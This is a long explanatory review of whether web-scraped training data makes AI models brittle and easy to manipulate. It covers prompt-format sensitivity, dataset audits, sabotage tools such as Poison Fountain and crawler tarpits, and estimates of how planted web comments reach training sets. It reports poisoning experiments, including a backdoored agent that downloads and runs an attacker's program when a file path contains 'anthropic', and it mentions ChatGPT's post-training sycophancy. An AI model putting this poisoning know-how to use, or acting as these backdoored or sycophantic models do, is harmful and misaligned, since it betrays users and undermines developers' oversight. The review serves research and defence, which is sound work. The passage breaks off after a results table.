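# Does web-scraped training data make AI models brittle and easy to manipulate?

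## The claim, the rival explanations and how they can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, and image models learn from similar collections of pictures. Developers gather much of this material by web scraping, or automatically copying public websites. The models do many things well, but a small change in the wording or layout of a question can change the answer, and people can manipulate a model into producing false or harmful output. One explanation is that the web contains errors, abuse and propaganda, so a model that learns from it will be unreliable. Other proposed causes are the structure of the network, the quantity that training optimises, and chance.

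If the data explanation is right, developers should put their effort into cleaning and documenting the data they collect. If it is wrong, or right only for some failures, they could spend a great deal on a cleaner dataset and still have models that are brittle and easy to manipulate.

### How developers make a language model

Web-scraped training data starts with a crawl, in which a program visits public web pages and saves their contents. The best-known archive of such pages is Common Crawl, which already held petabytes of data in 2021.

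Developers then curate the crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing in other sources. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of ever larger language models, describes two examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out crawled pages that resembled a reference set of Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from the forum site Reddit. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, another filtered crawl, leaves out every page that contained any word on a list of about 400 obscenities. A training set therefore combines a source dataset with somebody's curation choices, and this combination is known as a data recipe.

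In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in the curated text. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The training objective is to reduce the error in these predictions. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including ugly text, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

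Post-training turns it into one. *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that produces hate speech on request. A person marks the response as bad, and the training process uses that feedback to change the weights so that such responses become less likely. Once the developer releases the model, it receives prompts and produces answers token by token. If it works as an agent, it also reads web pages and the output of software tools.

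Language models therefore take in data at three stages. They learn from web text in pretraining and from examples and ratings in post-training, and they take in whatever they read in use. Developers choose the architecture, meaning the structure of the network and the way it represents its input, before pretraining starts. The objective is to reduce prediction error in pretraining and usually to increase some kind of reward in post-training. Training is simpler for image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures with the objective of getting the labels right.

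### Brittleness and manipulability

A model is brittle if it fails when an input changes in a way that should not matter, or differs somewhat from the training data. The standard measured example is prompt formatting. A prompt might put "Passage: " before a text and "Answer:" before the blank that the model must fill. Replacing the colons with dashes, or capitalizing the labels, does not change the meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used a grammar to generate such equivalent formats, sampled ten for each of 53 tasks, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning (post-training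 on instructions).

Part of this variation came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by which of the permitted answers they gave the highest probability, a common shortcut at the time, rather than by the answers they wrote. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared such shortcuts with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under the shortcut and 0.005 under the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

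*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) compared models' scores across five ways of requesting an answer. The average spread in scores ranged from 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B to 0.763 for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. Most of the gap came from answers that the scoring program could not parse. When the prompt demanded a bare data object with no markdown, Phi-4 wrapped its output in a markdown code block 85% of the time, and the scorer marked it wrong regardless of its content. Phi-4 did fail to follow the formatting instructions, and a program expecting a bare data object would have been unable to read the output. But these errors are little evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions correctly.

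Some sensitivity to the prompt template remains after these corrections. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average barely moved, 7 of the 50 questions got a different verdict under at least one of the 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, 24 of the 50 did, and across all six benchmarks the share was 27%. The average can stay flat while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. A flat average is therefore more reassuring to someone comparing models on a leaderboard than to someone asking a single question.

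The judge may also have weaknesses. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models, points to evidence that their reliability depends heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge when they swapped one judge model for another. This suggests that their results don't depend on the choice of judge, but it doesn't test whether they depend on the wording of the judge's instructions.

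The sources disagree on whether newer training has fixed the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, many of them on models of LLaMA-2's generation, that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves the sensitivity largely intact. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models and in those with instruction tuning. However, they measured sensitivity inside the model, by splitting its score for an answer into contributions from groups of words and tracking how far these shifted after a trivial change to the template. In their examples, most of the strong contributions shifted substantially even when the answer stayed the same. It is unclear how much users should care about instability that doesn't change the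 output. The fairest reading is probably that formatting sensitivity is a real weakness, but that it varies greatly between models and the most dramatic early figures overstate it.

Manipulability is how easily someone can steer a model into output that its developer or user does not want. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the output the attacker wants. Some attacks use the user's own prompt. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request it was trained to refuse. Other attacks, known as prompt injection, hide instructions in material that the model reads.

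A wrong result from a software tool can have a similar effect. *MemToC* (2026) is a benchmark for cases where a tool's output contradicts what a model has learned. How often each instruction-tuned model adopted the tool's wrong answer varied by 11 to 18 percentage points across three wordings of the same question. Anyone able to corrupt the tool could therefore steer some of the answers, though how often this worked would depend on the wording. A model that ignored its tools would be hard to manipulate in this way, but it would also be less useful because it would ignore correct results. When the experimenters removed a sentence telling the model that it could not call the tool again, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its own answers about as often as before but followed correct tool results 9.3 percentage points less often.

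### The data explanation

Bender and colleagues gave the best-known version of the data explanation in a section on "unfathomable" training data. Internet access is uneven, so a crawl overrepresents younger people and people in rich countries. The sites that developers favour draw on an even narrower group. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men, and surveys put women at 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering narrows the text further, because the obscenity list consists mostly of words about sex and so removes pages written by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography. The remaining text overrepresents dominant views, including prejudiced ones, and a model trained on it reproduces and can amplify them. Bender and colleagues cite an audit of GPT-2's training data that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites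 and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. They recommend collecting only as much data as the project has the budget to document.

This argument is mainly about prejudice and abuse in the output, and a model can be consistently prejudiced without being brittle. Bender and colleagues give a different reason for failures under small changes to a test. They argue that language pairs form with meaning and that a model trained on text alone gets only the form, so it succeeds by using superficial cues and fails when someone removes them. That explanation would apply equally to a model trained on flawless text and one trained on a web crawl.

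*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to addressing brittleness. The researchers interviewed 53 people who build AI for fields such as health, farming and conservation in India, the United States and several African countries. They use "data cascades" to mean compounding events in which a data problem causes harm later, in some cases after two or three years. 92% of interviewees reported at least one cascade, and 45% reported two or more in a given project. In one case, a model trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in clinics when small specks of dust appeared on the pictures. In another, slight movements of roadside cameras broke a system for detecting traffic violations.

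These are practitioners' own diagnoses, and nobody reran the projects with better data to see if the failures stopped. Web scraping also plays a small part in them, since 74% of the practitioners had collected data from scratch. The study is good evidence that people who deploy models run into data problems very often, but much weaker evidence about Common Crawl.

More recent writers make a broader claim. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, a proposal for regulating training data, write that many failures attributed to algorithms come from how the data is composed and governed. They cite a 2024 review by Jakubik and colleagues as tracing many failures of deployed systems to data collection and curation rather than model architecture. They propose a framework for choosing data but do not test whether data causes these failures. Corso and Cowan (2026), in *AI models are choking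 on junk data*, blame "junk data" for holding the field back. Corso co-founded a company that makes data tools and Cowan's firm has invested in it, so they have a stake in the answer. They write mostly about robots and self-driving cars, and they say that scraping the internet worked brilliantly for language models.

James Betker, then at OpenAI, made the most extreme version of the claim in a blog post called *The it in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker had trained many image generators and noticed that quite different networks trained on the same dataset ended up producing the same images, given enough weights and training time. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour depends on the dataset and "nothing else", whether the data is good or bad. If this is true, architecture and chance can explain very little, and any persistent weakness in a large, fully trained model must come from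 its data.

### Architecture, objective and chance

According to the architecture explanation, the weakness comes from how the network takes in and processes its input. A language model receives text as tokens, and different models split the same text differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. A change of capitals that a reader hardly notices can give the network a rather different sequence of tokens. The network's design may also matter. Qin and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, were generally more sensitive to prompt changes than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. If this explanation is right, two architectures trained on identical data should fail differently, and cleaning the data should leave much of the brittleness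 in place.

The objective explanation starts from the fact that training improves whatever quantity the developer chose, which is only a stand-in for what people want. A network can lower its prediction error by using any cue that helps, sensible or not. In post-training, a model rewarded for pleasing its raters may learn to agree with them when they are wrong. CSET reports that changes to post-training in April 2025 made ChatGPT more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), and that OpenAI withdrew the new version and revised the objective. It also reports that in April 2026 the combined effects of two post-training processes left GPT models strangely preoccupied with goblins. Davi Ottenheimer and Bruce Schneier make the general point in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that the mathematics and the training process can introduce faults "even with clean data".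 If this explanation is right, changing the reward while holding the data fixed should change how the model fails.

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different networks, which may have similar average scores but different weak spots. The chance explanation is that some of a model's failures are accidents of its training run and would not recur if the developer trained it again with a different seed. Even researchers who doubt that chance explains much have to allow for it when they compare one model trained on clean data with one trained on dirty data, because the difference could be luck. Randomness in training is separate from randomness when the model is used. Mehta put each prompt to the same model five times, without retraining it, and got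 more than one distinct answer in 42% of cases.

These explanations can all be partly true. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on models that write code, and treats training data as one contributor to defective code alongside architecture, optimisation, prompting and the method of choosing each token.

### Four meanings of "bad data"

People who blame bad data may have any of these in mind:

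- Errors are false statements, wrong labels, and garbled or outdated material. He and colleagues illustrate this with a Python module, urllib2, that current versions of the language no longer include. Old code on the web still uses it, and a model can copy it into new programs.
- Harmful content is abusive or dangerous material, whether or not it is accurate. Instructions for making a weapon may be entirely correct.
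- Planted content is material that someone publishes in order to change what a model learns, a practice called data poisoning. It can be fluent and look respectable. Sometimes it installs a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
- Narrow coverage means that nothing in the dataset is wrong but something is missing. The eye-disease images had this fault: they were accurate, and none of them had dust on it.

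The claim may hold for one of these and fail for another. A model could plausibly learn abuse from abusive pages, but it is much harder to see how false statements about history would teach it to answer differently when a label is in capitals. Narrow coverage is a better candidate for explaining that effect, since a model that has seen questions in only a few layouts might do badly on others. Researchers can test this by training a model on the same questions in several formats, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) does.

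Curation can also fix one fault and worsen another. Deleting every page that contains an obscenity reduces harmful content but narrows coverage. A few of the practitioners whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed deliberately added noisy images to their training sets because this made the models more robust, even though it lowered the quality of the data by ordinary standards.

### Three meanings of "cause"

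The weakest causal claim is that bad data is enough to produce a failure. To test it, an experimenter adds bad material to a training set, holds everything else fixed and compares the result with a control. Poisoning experiments and experiments that degrade the text both work this way. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), for example, gave four existing models further training on either junk posts from Twitter/X or control posts, with equal amounts of text and the same training procedure. The models trained on junk did worse on reasoning and safety tests. A result like this shows that a certain dose of bad data does harm. Dataset audits are needed to find out whether real training sets contain that dose, and even if they do, the failures of models in use may have other causes.

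A stronger claim is that the failure disappears when the data is clean. One good counterexample, a model that learned only from clean data and still fails, would refute this by showing that bad data is not necessary for the failure. Filtering experiments can test the claim, and so can mathematical results that derive a failure without assuming any fault in the data. Training a model on clean data after it has learned from bad data tests something different. The models in the "brain rot" experiment improved with further training on clean text but did not regain their original level. This is evidence about repair, but it leaves open how the models would have done without the junk. The verdict also depends on what "clean" means. The eye-disease model learned from spotless pictures and failed anyway, which counts against the claim if bad data means errors but is consistent with it if bad data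 means narrow coverage.

The most ambitious claim, which Betker makes, is that data explains most of the difference between models. Testing it requires experiments that vary the data, the architecture and the objective separately, with several seeds for each combination, so that researchers can compare the size of each effect with differences due to chance. Comparisons of released models are a poor substitute because they differ in many ways at once. Mehta's four models differ in size and maker as well as data, and Mehta treats size as a confounding factor. Qin and colleagues say that, for the same reason, their ranking of 50 models does not by itself show which families are more sensitive.

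Even a well-designed comparison is limited, because its result depends on how much each ingredient varies among the models compared. If every developer starts from much the same crawl, data will explain little of the difference between their models, even if the crawl causes a weakness they all share.

Evidence that meets these conditions is scarce. In research on code models, He and colleagues report that few studies isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and the conditions of use constant. Developers also often do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot reliably trace a bad output to its source.

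## What audits find in web-scraped training data

An audit of training data measures how much of a given kind of material a dataset contains. Companies keep most of their training data private, so auditors usually study Common Crawl or public datasets made from it, such as FineWeb, Dolma 3 and the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). These are too large to read in full, so auditors can draw a sample of documents or build an index, which records the documents that contain each word and makes the whole dataset searchable.

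Auditors then have to decide which documents count. A word list is fast but crude, because a page that condemns a slur may also contain it. A classifier, meaning a model trained on labelled examples, can take some context into account but also makes mistakes. People are usually more reliable but slow, so auditors of text mostly use them to check the automatic methods on a few hundred documents. The result can depend heavily on the method and on whether the auditor reports a share of pages, documents or words.

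### Hate speech and sexual content in Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sampled 1% of the files from Common Crawl's late 2020 crawl and filtered them by language, which left about 5.8 million pages. A word list flagged 6.38% of these pages for hate speech, a simple statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24%. They also found that 2.36% of pages contained at least one term from a list of words taken from adult websites.

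The three methods gave similar figures for hate speech but flagged different content. The word list caught racial slurs, the statistical classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages flagged by the neural network were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list figure also depends on Luccioni and Viviano's decision to count only pages with three or more listed terms. A threshold of one term would have raised the share to 17.78%, and a threshold of ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. They read samples of the flagged pages but give no error rate for any of the three methods. This evidence probably supports only a rough estimate of a few percent.

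The audit also tested a common curation method, in which a language model trained on a source such as Wikipedia scores each page by how predictable its text is, so that developers can keep the best-scoring pages. This worked fairly well against pornography. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 0.42% of pages in the best-scoring third and 3.11% in the worst-scoring third. The method did little about hate speech, presumably because hateful text can be as fluent as any other. The neural network flagged 5.77% of pages in the best third as hateful and 5.66% in the worst.

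Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). The raw figures therefore cover the material developers start with, and what remains after curation matters more.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a tool for searching training data without sampling. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of filtered text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, which a Swiss project had prepared for training a language model. Most searches took a fraction of a second. They also searched parts of an English dataset that its makers had filtered for educational value.

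The search results show why a count of hits is hard to interpret. Of the top five results for "vaccines cause autism" in the English data, one promoted the claim, one contained the question of whether it was true, followed by the answer "No", and three were about court cases over it. A model might learn the correct answer about vaccines from a page that a keyword search would count as misinformation. A search of the German data for an insult meaning roughly "shut your face" returned a translation page and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

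### Spam in Chinese datasets

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures, in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They audited 11 public Chinese datasets and the Chinese part of six Common Crawl snapshots, one from each February between 2021 and 2026. They ran a sample of each dataset through the kind of algorithm that developers use to build a model's vocabulary. It repeatedly merges characters that often occur together, so a phrase that thousands of spam pages repeat ends up as a single token. They used this method instead of starting from a word list because spammers keep changing their vocabulary. A language model then sorted the tokens into categories, using web search results for each token as context.

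The sorting seems accurate enough for the purpose. The model agreed with expert labels on 97.32% of the tokens held back for testing, and when the researchers relabelled tokens at the model's error rate, no year's total changed by more than 1.55 percentage points.

A token counts as polluted here if it relates to pornography, gambling, online games or online video, or if it is an odd fragment with no clear meaning. The polluted share was below 1% in the five cleanest datasets, but 25.41% in mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, and 83.38% in OSCAR, which its makers intend as raw material. In the Common Crawl snapshots, the share rose from 35% in 2021 to 63% in 2023, fell back to 35% in 2024, and rose to 80% in 2026. Most of this was pornography.

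Zhang, Tang and colleagues counted tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not pages. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so the measure leaves out much ordinary vocabulary but includes the long stock phrases that pornographic sites repeat. The definition of pollution is also broad and includes "watch online" and the name of a popular game, *Honor of Kings*. The 80% figure shows that spam is abundant in the Chinese crawl, but the share of polluted pages might well be much lower.

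Comparisons between datasets are more informative because the same measure applies to each. For example, the full ChineseWebText dataset had 2.35% polluted tokens, while a version restricted to high-scoring text had 0.50%. Curation evidently removes most of this material. Blocklists are unlikely to be enough, since 96% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 datasets.

None of this transfers directly to English, which makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, compared with 5% for Chinese. English spam tends to consist of multi-word phrases, which the algorithm splits into individual words that look harmless.

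### Wrong labels in image datasets

Audits of labelled image datasets look for wrong labels. The best-known of these datasets is ImageNet, in which each photograph has one of 1,000 labels. The label often reflects the search query used to find the photograph rather than what a viewer would notice in it.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags, which implies that at least 3.3% of labels were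 wrong. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, at least 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or about 6%.

The earlier figure was a minimum, because nobody checked the examples the algorithm had passed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images with a team of seven trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

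These errors are in the test rather than the training data, so they mainly make a correct model look wrong. This matters for claims about brittleness because researchers often build difficult tests from images that existing models fail on. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and examined the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of the images for which relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were suitable for a hard test, with a correct label and a single object.

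Wrong labels undermine some published tests more than others. In ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that models had misclassified, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct answer among those the test accepts. In ImageNet-A, another test of this type, Guo's annotator found that about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. This may be because people selected clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A after the screening. Even on the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, scoring the best model against corrected labels changed its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Some apparent failures of image models are therefore labeling errors, but these errors don't account for the difficulty of the tests.

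### Text designed to sabotage training

Some people publish material to damage AI models or waste the time of crawlers, the programs that collect data for them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three tools used for this. Poison Fountain is a web service that produces text and code with deliberate mistakes, and website owners can serve its output to crawlers instead of their real pages. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages.

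The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had three people check a sample of 322. They called a document defective if it used a function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. Of the 164 code samples, 66.5% were defective. One defective sample looked like routine code for saving a list, but it tried to save the list only when there wasn't one.

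In a test, the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters look at the form of a file, and 99.7% of the sabotaged code had valid syntax. Of the checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

This is strong evidence that the filters don't detect deliberate mistakes, but weaker evidence about how much worse the sabotaged code is than ordinary code. Ordinary code has bugs too, and the human check covered only Poison Fountain's output. StarCoder2's developers took code from public repositories, so somebody would have to upload the sabotaged files there before they could reach a similar dataset. A tool for doing this exists, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much it has uploaded.

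C4's filters let through 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose, FineWeb's let through 13.0%, and those of DCLM-baseline, another public dataset, let through 0.1%. Most of the rejected documents failed because too few of their words contained a letter, but genuine technical documentation failed for this reason even more often.

The tarpits are an even clearer example of filters responding to a page's form. The researchers rebuilt one tarpit's page format and filled it with computer-generated nonsense. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but only 16.4% without the full stops.

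Better filters would have to judge whether a document is correct, which is hard to automate. The three human checkers agreed closely about which documents were defective, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Six language models given the same definitions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts.

Very little of this material has turned up in real datasets so far. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and only 14 of these came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from Nepenthes, which was fluent-looking nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas. They had predicted about one, using their copy of FineWeb's filters. A single page in a dataset that large is very unlikely to affect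 a model, but it confirms that tarpit pages can reach a published training set.

### How often a planted comment would reach a training set

An attacker with a particular goal would want to place text on many ordinary websites, and comment sections are an obvious way to do it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this would work by multiplying three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments, that a planted comment survives when a program extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes curation.

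For the first figure, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They worked on stored copies of the pages and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the edited pages through the software used for Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open Olmo 3 models.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
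|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages, so the overall figure is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. Pages with their original comments passed curation 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made little difference to whether a page passed.

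Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of documents in a finished dataset. Filtering discards most crawled pages, so the same planted pages would make up more than 0.13% of what remains.

Other factors would lower the estimate, perhaps by more. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can comment on every page that has comments. In a larger count from the same snapshot, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only pages like these would reduce the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03% if the other steps stayed the same. Spam filters and moderators would presumably reduce it further, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that stored pages don't show these defences. Their figure is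 best read as a rough upper limit for an attacker who tries every page, calculated with one developer's filters.

But an attacker may need far less than Wikipedia's share. Graf and colleagues set the target at 250 documents because that many were enough to install a backdoor in an earlier experiment. A comment successfully posted on a page the crawler later visits has about a 4% chance of reaching the dataset (71.9% × 5.5%). On these figures, roughly 6,300 such comments would be enough, and automated tools could easily post that many. Most of the doubts about the 0.13% don't affect this conclusion, since it doesn't depend on how many websites have open comment sections as long as there are several thousand.

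Some routes for planting text in training data, and some kinds of planted text, work much less well than others. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code and Common Crawl doesn't run it. They also tested a newer curation method in which a language model rewrites each page in cleaner prose. Rewriting removed nearly all random strings of characters and most of the trigger phrases that a backdoor would need, but 65.3% of documents kept a planted claim that one company or product was better than another. Rewriting may therefore be a useful defence against backdoors but a much weaker one against propaganda.

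### From presence to cause

Audits measure how much bad material real datasets contain, but finding it doesn't show that it makes models brittle or easy to manipulate. Luccioni and Viviano left the effect on models to future work, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no models on the output they collected. Graf and colleagues trained some small models on planted text, but in an experiment separate from their estimate.

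Material from the web sometimes shows up recognizably in AI products. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite reports that many of the longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases from spam, gambling and pornography sites, and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had inserted Chinese gambling phrases into its output. Such phrases most likely come from training data. This is reasonable evidence that spam in the data can cause spam in the output, although the Codex cases are users' reports on a forum. There is little evidence here about whether the same spam makes a model easier to jailbreak or more sensitive to the layout of a prompt.

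Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The most likely explanation is that ImageNet's training labels contain the same systematic mistakes and that larger networks learned them more thoroughly. The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues fits this explanation. Under the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for general-purpose models that accept images. Both results compare existing models that differ in many ways, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive. A classifier that has learned to mistake one species of snake for another is also making a consistent error, which is different from being brittle.

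The audits also miss narrow coverage, which seemed the kind of bad data most likely to explain brittleness, because they count only what is present in a dataset. Some gaps are well known. The Mozilla Foundation notes that Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to and is heavily skewed towards English. But none of these audits measured, for instance, how many different layouts of a question a dataset contains. A low count of harmful pages would not guarantee a harmless model either. Luccioni and Viviano raise the possibility that a model could combine several innocuous documents into something objectionable.

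Outsiders don't know how much bad data the most widely used models were trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that companies were least transparent about training data, as they had been in 2023 and 2024. Within that area, they were most open about the size of their datasets, but only five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed it. The companies' private filters may be better than the public ones that let through sabotaged code and planted comments, but outsiders cannot check.

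## What happens when text is planted in training data on purpose

Poisoning experiments test whether specific training text causes a model's behavior, a question that audits leave open. Researchers compare a model trained on planted text with one trained without it. They often try to teach a behavior that a model would never learn by accident, such as producing gibberish after a particular nonsense phrase. If only the poisoned model does this, the planted text is almost certainly the cause.

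### Early work

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could get material into real datasets. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. If a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and change the pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted a check that detects changed files. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

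Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison planted in pretraining data would survive post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then gave the models ordinary assistant training on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not survive safety training. The gibberish behaviour survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were planted.

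### A constant number or a constant share

If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text (a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter). Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data and trained every combination with three random seeds. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text.

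The planted documents were again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The planted text was therefore 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller. The attack worked on both models with 250 documents. If it had required the same share at both sizes, the largest model would have needed about 9.1 million planted tokens, or roughly 5,400 documents.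 Adding more clean text therefore doesn't make this kind of attack much harder.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so the model can't learn from it what should follow the trigger.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they planted examples to make a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. This held even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

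Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. So although 250 documents are enough to plant a simple behaviour in a model that has just finished pretraining, that behaviour may not last into the finished product.

### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more harmful behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. The behaviour was to write a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were planted. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training, which turned them into agents that carry out requests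 by writing computer commands.

The main trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". An Anthropic employee might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to supply the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested the agents on 995 requests with paths that did not appear in the planted documents, and gave each agent 32 tries at each request. The table shows the average across three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

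| Model size | Requests on which the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries | Single tries on which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

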